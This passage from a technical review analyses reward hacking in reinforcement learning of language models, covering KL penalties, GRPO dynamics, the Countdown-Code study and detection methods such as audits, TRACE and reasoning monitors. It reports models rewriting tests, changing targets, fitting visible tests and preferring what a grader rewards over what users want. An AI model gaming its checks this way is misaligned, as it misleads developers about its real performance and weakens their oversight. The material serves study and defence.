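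Switching to k3 prevents negative estimates. In the minimum-length example, k3 is about 4.9 per token, so the policy would receive a penalty of about 98 instead of a bonus of 42. But training collapsed when Shah and colleagues used k3 in the reward. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion language models, rejects k1 because negative estimates could reward the model by mistake. It uses $k_2 = (\log u)^2/2$ in the loss instead, which is also never negative. The value of k2 is biased, but Tang and Munos show that differentiating it gives the correct gradient for a single choice.

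### Training without a penalty

Developers of several newer models also omit the penalty. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 with neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a command-line terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero in the final version. The DeepSeek developers found that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics sometimes does best with a weak penalty or none.

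Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This generalization is reasonable for a good answer checker, but less so for one with systematic errors, as the collapse with the "python" trigger showed.

In the example with three kinds of response, the KL penalty is the only term that distinguishes between accepted responses. Without it, a policy that always uses the exploit earns the same reward as one that is always correct. Among policies whose responses are all accepted, the penalty is smallest for the one that keeps the reference policy's ratio of correct answers to exploits, which has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats. Using only the exploit adds 1.6 nats, which increases the penalty by 0.8 points of reward with $\beta = 0.5$ but by only 0.0016 with $\beta = 0.001$. The penalty also works against improvement, since giving only correct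 answers adds 0.2 nats. If the reference policy had favoured the exploit, the penalty would favour it too.

The penalty can still help keep training stable. In large training runs, some computers generate rollouts while others update the policy, so the rollouts often come from a version several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles under these conditions, with a small $\beta$ of 0.005. Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but became unstable without a penalty.

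### Resetting the reference

Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference policy to the current policy closed the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of the book on RLHF, that the reference policy is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

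The formula for the optimum shows what resets do. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $m$ rounds

$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a single round with a weight of $\beta/m$. Five rounds with $\beta = 0.5$ would give the $\beta = 0.1$ row of the earlier table. An exploit with the same reward as a correct answer keeps its share throughout, but any advantage in reward compounds. If a reward model scores the exploit half a point higher, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 2.7 in one round and 148 in five.

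Resetting the reference policy also restarts the reported KL divergence from zero, so it can be small even when the policy has drifted far from the original model. If the policy has already learned an exploit, the new reference contains it, and the penalty discourages unlearning it. A trainer therefore needs to check for exploits before each reset and keep measuring the distance from the original checkpoint.

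### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

Developers who have dropped the reference policy often instead limit how far the policy being updated moves from the policy that generated the rollouts. The two policies differ because trainers use one large batch of rollouts for several updates, and because the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. Lambert reports that in agent training, with more than 20 turns per rollout, this mismatch has become a more pressing cause of failure than distance from the starting model. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

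The DeepSeek developers leave a rollout's reward term out of the update if the rollout has a negative advantage and its tokens have become much less probable since sampling. The second condition is met when the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the tokens exceeds a threshold, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one. Other methods exclude individual tokens. DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization) excludes a token when the estimated divergence between the two policies is too large, and the GLM-5 and Kimi teams use similar rules based on the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two policies.

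These rules make each update more reliable, but they don't limit how far the policy can move in total, because the sampling policy moves along with training. If they allow the odds of an exploit to grow by 5 percent per update, an exploit that starts at one response in a thousand could still reach one in two after about 142 updates. The DeepSeek rule applies only to rollouts with a negative advantage, so it never excludes an exploit that the verifier has rewarded.

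Limiting the size of each policy update may still have some effect on hacking. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy and so also makes divergence from the starting policy grow much more slowly. This indirect restraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

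## How the policy update spreads or suppresses an exploit

Limits on update size slow the policy's change, but the direction of that change depends on the advantages. GRPO computes advantages from rewards alone, so an exploit that the grader accepts gets the same advantage as a correct answer to the same prompt. Whether an exploit spreads or dies out depends largely on how often the policy produces it at the start of training and how many prompts it works on.

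### Two groups of eight rollouts

In its usual form, GRPO divides each rollout's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a prompt. One solves the task, one uses an exploit that the verifier accepts, and six fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct response and the exploit each get an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$. On a harder prompt, the exploit may be the only response that passes. The average is then 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the exploit's advantage is +2.65. The table shows three other cases.

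| Result for the group of eight | Each correct response | Exploit | Each other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exploit passes | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One correct response and the exploit pass | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Three correct responses and the exploit pass | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Seven correct responses and the exploit pass | 0 | 0 | none |
| Seven correct responses pass and the exploit fails | +0.38 | −2.65 | none |

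The update reinforces an exploit most strongly on prompts that the policy can't otherwise solve. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from dividing by the standard deviation, since the undivided advantages would be 0.875 and 0.75. When every response passes, the update has no effect on the exploit. When the verifier rejects the exploit on a prompt that the policy usually solves, the update suppresses it as strongly as it reinforces it in the first row.

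### Common responses grow faster

Equal advantages don't lead to equal growth, because a response that the policy samples more often gets its push more often. Li and colleagues give the rule for a policy with separate weights for each prompt. If $\pi_H$ is the probability of an exploit, $\pi_G$ that of the correct answer and $p$ the share of responses that the verifier accepts, then, up to a constant factor,

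$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_H}{\pi_G} = (\pi_H - \pi_G)(1-p).$$

Among the responses that the verifier accepts, the policy update increases the share of whichever is already more common. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.20 for the correct answer, 0.05 for an exploit that the verifier also accepts, and 0.75 for a response that the verifier rejects. By the time the verifier accepts 90 percent of responses, the exploit's share of accepted responses has fallen from 20 to about 6 percent. If the correct answer starts at 0.01 instead, the exploit's share rises from 83 to 98 percent. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would have kept the exploit's starting share in both cases.

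Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines such "rich-get-richer" dynamics to show how a model's traits before reinforcement learning affect the result. These dynamics disfavour a rare exploit on easy prompts but favour it on hard prompts, where it may already be more common than the correct answer.

### What makes the exploit share grow

A real network uses the same weights for every prompt and response, so making one response more likely also changes the others. Moya and colleagues derive how this affects $q$, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group of responses, they compute a score, which is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that group's probability fastest. With $s_G$ for correct responses, $s_H$ for accepted errors and $s_N$ for rejected responses,

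$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\Big].$$

The term with $q$, the "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

The other term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. For example, a coding agent that learns to open and run the test file may become more likely to solve tasks, but its chance of editing the tests may rise even more. If learning to solve tasks makes errors less likely relative to correct answers, leakage is negative and can outweigh the hack bias.

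For the prompt with three responses, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the exploit's share grows exactly when exploits make up more than half of accepted responses. This matches the earlier rule that an exploit grows when it is more common than the correct answer. In a shared network, leakage has no fixed value, and an exploit can start growing from a much smaller share.

Let $p$ be the fraction of responses accepted and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are exploits. A growing exploit share makes the policy worse only when it outweighs the gain from rising acceptance, that is, when $p\dot q > (1-q)\dot p$. If acceptance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the exploit share rises from 0.1 to 0.4, correct responses fall from 0.54 to 0.48 of the total. They would have increased if the exploit share had stayed below 0.325.

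The derivation assumes exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. It also describes only one point in training, because the scores change as the policy learns. So it explains how an exploit can reinforce its own growth but doesn't predict whether that growth will continue.

### Inheritance or amplification

Researchers disagree about whether a trained model inherits its exploits from the starting model or reinforcement learning amplifies them. Several results support inheritance. The KL-regularized optimum keeps accepted responses in the same proportions as in the starting model, and random verifier noise mostly slows learning. With leaky test suites, the share of accepted errors did not grow, and Zhang found that the 55 wrong programs in the largest category of errors were all different and showed no signs of deliberate cheating.

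Other experiments also support the idea that the policy update amplifies exploits. Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in a verifier, and exploiting those errors came to dominate their training runs. Helff and colleagues trained models on puzzles about trains, and the models increasingly listed labels instead of finding rules.

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "amplify". If training makes every accepted response to a prompt four times as common, the exploit also becomes four times as common, but its share of accepted responses stays the same. The two accounts make different predictions only about that share, or about whether correct answers become less common.

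### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which both the proxy reward and the true reward can be measured exactly. The model receives several numbers and must combine them, using each once, to reach a target. One Python file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, another contains the test, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The model can therefore cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

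The researchers first trained eight existing models with GRPO, using the proxy reward and a basic format reward. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six improved at arithmetic, although the same loophole was available to them.

They then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But about 1.2 percent of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had written when it could not find an answer.

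After fine-tuning, the models that had resisted cheating still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning changed this within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training and more than 96 percent in the final evaluation. Some models also stopped producing correct solutions they had produced before. Filtering can't explain this loss, because raising the acceptance rate without changing the mix of accepted answers makes correct answers more common on every prompt.

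A control run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives the clearest evidence about the cause. The researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the average true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This model had therefore learned the exploit from a small number of hacks in the fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning had spread it.

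Other models were less susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated even after the same preparation, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. To check whether the smaller models had seen too few hacks, the researchers fine-tuned three models with about 3 billion parameters on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Cheating started later with 5 percent hacks than with the higher proportions. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80 percent in every case, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent when trained on 5 percent hacks and at roughly 45 to 52 percent when trained on 10 or 20 percent.

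Khalifa and colleagues attribute the effect to the proportion of hacks. In a dataset of fixed size, however, a higher proportion also means more hacks, so this experiment can't separate the effect of proportion from that of number. The earlier run provides some support for their view. Llama-3.2-3B cheated more after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000 solutions than after seeing nearly 200 among 15,599, although the two runs also differed in the total amount of fine-tuning.

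The fine-tuning data may also have determined which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead. The models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Transfer and remedies

Training on arithmetic also made the models more likely to exploit visible tests when programming. Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval, showing up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. They used gpt-5-nano to find solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share with these exploits rose from 4 percent in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41 percent after reinforcement learning, and from 3 to 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.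 In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 percent after fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

The models had learned to tamper with a test in Countdown-Code, but in HumanEval they wrote code that fitted the tests, which suggests that they had learned something more general than tampering. The exact rates are less certain, because agreement between gpt-5-nano and human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

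The researchers also tried reducing the reward for hacks by 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and larger ones worked better. The penalties also reduced exploits on HumanEval, from 38 to 15 percent at the largest penalty. Instructions not to tamper with the tests suppressed cheating faster but made the model worse at solving the task, and with the stricter instructions, true reward fell to zero.

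Under GRPO, a penalty that reduces a hack's reward without removing it works mainly on prompts where the policy sometimes finds a correct answer. Suppose a hack earns 0.25 instead of 1. In a group with one correct response, one hack and six failures, the correct response has an advantage of +2.56 and the hack only +0.28. But if the hack is the only response with any reward, its advantage is +2.65, the same as with a reward of 1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the reduction. Setting the hack's reward to zero avoids this problem if the detector catches the hack.

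*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested another remedy on Countdown-Code, using a set of demonstrations in which 10 percent were hacks. Ordinary training on the proxy reward quickly led to cheating. Adding a reward learned from the demonstrations brought accuracy almost to the level of training on the true reward, with very little cheating. This method depends on most of the demonstrations being good.

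Moya and colleagues instead correct the update by auditing some of the accepted responses to see whether they are right. Without the correction, reward rose while correctness fell in their language-model experiment, and the correction reversed this trend. They prove that the verifier's feedback alone can't guarantee such a result.

### One exploit, many prompts

Li and colleagues propose that the two accounts disagree partly because they concern different kinds of exploit. In a network with shared weights, an exploit gets a push from every prompt on which the policy produces it. Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer with equal probability on all prompts, the verifier accepts it on a share $u$ of them, and the overall acceptance rate is $p$ on every prompt. Before division by the standard deviation, the answer has an advantage of $1-p$ where the verifier accepts it and $-p$ where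 the verifier rejects it. The average is

$$u(1-p) - (1-u)p = u - p.$$

An exploit that works on 30 percent of prompts becomes more common while the policy passes less than 30 percent of the time, and less common once the pass rate exceeds that. An exploit that works on every prompt spreads until the policy always passes. Prompts on which the policy uses an exploit more often have more weight in the update, so an exploit can also spread if the policy uses it mostly where the verifier accepts it.

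This calculation covers only one effect of sharing weights, and Li and colleagues find that others are about as large. It indicates a direction but can't predict the size of the change.

The researchers tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems, with both factors between 2 and 9. The model was a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters. It could give only 100 answers, the strings from "00" to "99", so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong string. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, without changing the number of errors the verifier accepted.

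The starting model answered 44.1 percent of problems correctly. On average, 12.8 percent of the probability it gave to accepted answers on a problem went to the wrong string. When each wrong string worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent, and accuracy reached 97.4 percent. When one wrong string worked on every problem, the average final share was 16.0 percent, and accuracy reached 84.0 percent.

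The 0.160 is an average over ten runs whose final shares ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, slightly below the starting share, so it isn't clear evidence that training amplified the exploit. At most, the runs show that training no longer reliably suppressed the exploit in that setting. Other training settings gave a clearer result.

| Training method | Change in exploit share, string accepted on one problem | Change in exploit share, string accepted on all 64 |
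|---|---|---|
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam optimizer, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with groups of eight sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |

The learning rate can also reverse the result for narrow exploits. At the two highest rates with Adam, all ten runs amplified even strings that worked on only one problem, and accuracy collapsed in that condition. The difference between narrow and widespread exploits is more reliable, since at every learning rate where training converged, the exploit share ended higher when more problems accepted the same wrong answer.

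To test whether shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted the string made almost no difference. Even when all 64 accepted it, the exploit share fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9 percent.

This matters when repairing a verifier. Li and colleagues trained a model using a verifier with both widespread and scattered errors, then removed either the widespread error or an equal number of scattered ones. Removing the widespread error led to higher accuracy than removing the scattered ones, by 8 points at a learning rate of 0.001 and 38 points at 0.003. The verifier reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it alone would not have shown which repair was better.

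A KL penalty pulled the exploit share back towards its starting value. For strings that worked on only one problem, a strong penalty stopped training from suppressing the exploit and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

The idea fits some of the conflicting evidence. In Zhang's test suites, each weak test accepts different wrong programs, while rewriting the test in Countdown-Code works on every problem. But Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not measured how widespread the exploits are in those experiments. Each exploit in their own model was a single string that they planted during fine-tuning, whereas an exploit in a large language model may be a general method that looks different on every prompt.

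An exploit may not spread even if it would earn reward on every problem. In Countdown-Code, six of the eight original models ignored a loophole that was present in every problem. A plausible reason is that they almost never sampled it, so the update had almost nothing to reinforce.

### Predicting which behaviours spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts gains in reward with an equation from population genetics. The equation combines how common a behaviour is in the fine-tuned starting model with its selective advantage, meaning how many within-group standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. The developers fitted a single constant, the speed of learning, on one run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. This was better than a prediction based only on what the fine-tuned model could achieve in several attempts.

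The equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different rewards, using the same constant and measurements taken before reinforcement learning. The developers found that the fine-tuned model helped predict later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how often each misbehaviour occurred. An audit of the starting model is therefore more useful if it also measures how the reward scores each behaviour it finds.

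EleutherAI's attempts to produce reward hacking show how slowly an exploit can spread. Its dataset had about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own vulnerable verifier. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a comment containing a particular string. Others were hard to find, such as changing the test inputs before the verifier used them to calculate the expected outputs. The problem descriptions contained enough hints to work out the exploit in principle.

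The researchers mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried giving the models a single attempt or several attempts with feedback, and they varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. Hacking spread faster only when the prompt told the models to look for exploits.

A later fine-tuning experiment suggests that the choice of model matters. The researchers trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. Qwen had therefore learned to exploit new verifiers but seldom did so unless asked. EleutherAI suspects this also explains why hacking spread so slowly in its reinforcement learning runs.

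The mechanism Li and colleagues describe may have contributed. With 26 vulnerable verifiers, a trick that works on one may fail on most of the others. Because training on all of them updates the same weights, those failures would make the model less likely to use the trick on any of them. EleutherAI's experiments don't test this explanation, and varying the mixture of exploits did not solve the problem.

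### Length changes that come from the loss

The update can also change response length in a way that resembles reward hacking. GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so each token gets the response's advantage divided by the response's length.

If two failed responses in the same group each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 200 tokens and the other 2,000, each token gets a push of −0.0029 in the short response and −0.00029 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long response only a tenth as strongly. Among correct responses, the effect favours short ones, which get a stronger positive push per token. On prompts that the policy mostly fails, its wrong answers can thus grow longer even though no part of the reward favours length.

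Average response length can rise because some reward models encourage padding or because the loss divides by each response's length. Plotting the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately helps distinguish these causes. If a flawed reward favors length, longer responses should score higher. If the loss is responsible, the growth should be mainly among wrong responses, and it should stop when the trainer divides by a constant instead. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards.

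The same averaging can help a short exploit spread. If a 20-token exploit and a 2,000-token derivation both pass with an advantage of +1.73, GRPO reinforces each token of the exploit 100 times as strongly because the exploit is shorter, regardless of which response is correct.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

A policy can also learn a general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which could earn reward in almost every environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

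Training on a wider variety of environments protects against narrow exploits because fewer updates can reinforce each one. Suppose a run divides 1,000 updates equally among 10 environments. Only 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works in a single environment, while all 1,000 can reinforce a general strategy. With 500 environments, only two updates can reinforce the trick. Variety therefore gives general strategies an advantage, whether they solve tasks honestly or please the grader.

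*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. In that model, making reward-seeking rare before training keeps it from dominating only up to a certain level of variety.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore tests cases where the two differ. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later checkpoints more often chose what the grader rewarded.

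The result may not apply to all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026, blog post) tried the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Both experiments compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, so testing the prediction about variety would require runs with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments.

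## Telling reward hacking from real improvement

Reward can rise because the model does better work, because more of its errors are rewarded, or both. Training logs also contain responses, gradients and KL estimates, but they can't show which is happening without some outside knowledge of what counts as correct.

### Why verifier feedback is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove this for a verifier that accepts or rejects each response. They compare two cases with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices. Every response the verifier accepts is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. The policy samples the same first batch in both cases and the verifier gives the same verdicts, so the update and the next batch are also the same. This repeats at every step, making the two training records identical. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore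 raise an alarm equally often in both cases, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that errors exist doesn't help find them. For any accepted response, some labelling of responses fits the record but makes the monitor wrong at least half the time. The record alone also isn't enough to choose a safe repair. If correct responses and accepted errors swapped labels, an adjustment that removed errors would remove correct responses instead. This also applies to the KL penalty, since it depends only on the policy and the reference policy.

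The proof assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. The limit still holds if the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses. But the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible labelling of responses, and knowledge of the task can rule out many labellings. Anyone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can reject a labelling that counts 54 as correct. Detecting hacking therefore requires either outside information about correctness or an assumption about how hacking differs from honest work.

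### Comparing with a stricter scorer

One source of outside information is a second scorer that checks more than the training reward does. Researchers save responses from several checkpoints, score them with both the training reward and the second scorer, and track the gap between the average scores. The second scorer must not influence training or the choice of the final checkpoint, or the policy may exploit its errors too. The experiments on the renamed train puzzles and on the access-rule task with an exact true reward both used this approach.

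In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The trained model scored 67.9 percent on new problems with the same leak, but 5.7 percent on a stricter test. That test added a second version of each problem with a wrong answer in the prompt, and counted a problem as solved only if the model answered both versions correctly. On this test, an early checkpoint of the same kind of run scored 30.5 percent, and a model trained without the leak scored 48.4 percent.

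The size of the gap between the training reward and a stricter score at one checkpoint is weak evidence of reward hacking, because the stricter scorer may also reject correct answers. Changes in the two scores are more informative. Suppose the training reward rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the stricter score rises from 45 to 60 percent, the model has improved even though the gap has grown from 5 to 20 points, but the improvement is about half the rise in reward. If the stricter score falls from 45 to 40 percent, the model has hacked its reward.

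A gap that stays small does not rule out reward hacking, since both scorers may accept the same errors. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policies that learned to mislead judges also received rising scores from the gold judge.

### Auditing accepted responses

People can audit responses for errors that no automatic scorer covers. The audit needs a random sample of the responses the scorer accepted and a reviewer who can tell whether each one is right. Reviewing only suspicious responses may uncover more exploits, but it can't show how common they are.

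If a reviewer checks $n$ accepted responses and finds no errors, the highest error rate $e$ that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 clean audits, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 clean audits, and ruling out one above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

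If the reviewer finds 8 errors in 100 audits, the 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from about 4 to 15 percent. Two errors in 100 at an early checkpoint give an interval of roughly 0.5 to 7 percent. The two intervals overlap, so the rise from 2 to 8 errors could be chance. With 400 audits at each checkpoint and the same error rates, the intervals would be about 1 to 4 percent and 6 to 11 percent, and the rise would be clear.

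A small audit can still show whether the model has improved. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50 to 70 percent, and audits of 100 accepted responses find 2 errors before the rise and 8 after it. Even if the true error rate after the rise is 15 percent, accepted correct responses make up 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5 percent of all responses, compared with at most 50 percent before. The model has therefore improved, although errors may also make up a larger share of the accepted responses.

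These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the reviewer. If the reviewer notices 60 percent of errors, 100 clean audits are compatible with a true error rate of about 5 percent. Reviewers can also be too strict or apply a faulty standard. In Zhang's review of programs that had failed an extended test suite, about half of the failures were not real bugs.

### Using audits to correct the update

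Moya and colleagues also use audits during training. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error, so that $p = p_G + p_H$ is the acceptance rate. From the audits, the trainer estimates $h$, the gradient of $p_H$, which is the direction in the weights that makes errors more common fastest. Moving the weights the opposite way makes errors rarer, but it can also make correct responses rarer, because both depend on the same weights. The correction therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, the gradient of the acceptance rate:

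$$v = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

The trainer corrects the ordinary update by subtracting a multiple of $v$. A small step along $v$ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so any probability removed from errors goes to correct responses. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the reward's push towards errors. If the reviewer checks only a random quarter of accepted responses, each error found counts four times. This keeps the estimate of $h$ right on average but makes it noisier.

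They tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a key for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the answer had 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint that ended in the right pair but was otherwise wrong, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table shows averages over five runs on new problems.

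| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted (percent) | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | None | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| GRPO with the correction | All | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with the correction | Half | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| GRPO with the correction | A quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| GRPO, subtracting $h$ unchanged | All | 99.7 | 98.4 |

Ordinary GRPO and the corrected runs look equally successful if acceptance is the only measure. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses instead of all of them reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

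Removing the part along $g$ helped the model reach its final accuracy sooner but did not raise that accuracy. On a separate set of problems, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0 percent with the full correction and 65.6 percent with $h$ subtracted unchanged.

The results with partial audits are more useful than those with full audits, because a trainer who knows whether every accepted response is right could simply reward the right ones. The task was also well suited to auditing because the labels were exact and copied hints already made up 56 percent of accepted responses at the start. If an exploit appeared in one accepted response in a thousand, 72 audits would have about a 7 percent chance of including it.

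### How early the model earns the reward

Another approach uses no labels and instead assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* bases a test called TRACE on this assumption. The test requires access to the model, its written reasoning, the training reward and the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. The tester cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and records the average reward at each cut. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used.

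Suppose a model answers after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its reasoning. In the table, the honest solver needs most of its reasoning to find the answer, while the hacker can already see a leaked answer in the prompt.

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solver | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Hacker | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

TRACE flags a response as a hack if its score is above the starting model's average. To measure accuracy, the researchers planted loopholes and identified the true hacks by removing the loophole or, for leaked answers, by replacing the right answer with a wrong one. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With answers leaked throughout the training data, TRACE reached an F1 of almost 1.0 in mathematics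 and about 0.6 in programming. A language model that read the reasoning reached about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in programming. When only part of the mathematics data had a loophole, TRACE's F1 still rose above 0.8.

In these experiments, response length and KL divergence changed in similar ways in the hacking and honest runs, so neither measure separated the two models. TRACE scores also helped locate a loophole. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them, and it identified the leaked problem numbers.

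A later evaluation was less favourable to TRACE, which was weakest in the early period, when a warning would be most useful. Wang and colleagues, a group that shares a member with the TRACE team, measured its F1 at checkpoints where hacking was present but not yet dominant. TRACE scored around 60 percent on programming and on multiple-choice logic problems. In mathematics it reached at most 53 percent in the early steps, before hacking was obvious in the text.

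Several conditions can mislead it:

- On multiple-choice questions, a model can guess without using its reasoning, so an early answer says little about a loophole.
- A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer gets a high score without cheating. Comparing it with the starting model on clean questions can correct for this.
- If the starting model already hacks, the threshold is too high and the test misses later hacks.
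- A model that stops writing any reasoning leaves nothing to cut. This happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to exploit a faulty code checker.

Real improvement could also raise the score, since a model that gets better at a kind of problem may need less reasoning to solve it. The scores of honestly trained models stayed flat in these experiments, but the runs were short. A test for low effort might also miss an exploit that takes a lot of work, such as finding and rewriting a grading script.

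Monitoring the model's reasoning for reward hacking worked better when the leaked answer was harder to use. If the prompt gave "3x3+3" instead of 12, the model had to do the calculation in its reasoning, where a 72-billion-parameter monitor could detect it. However, training a model against a check on its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

### Gradients and weight changes

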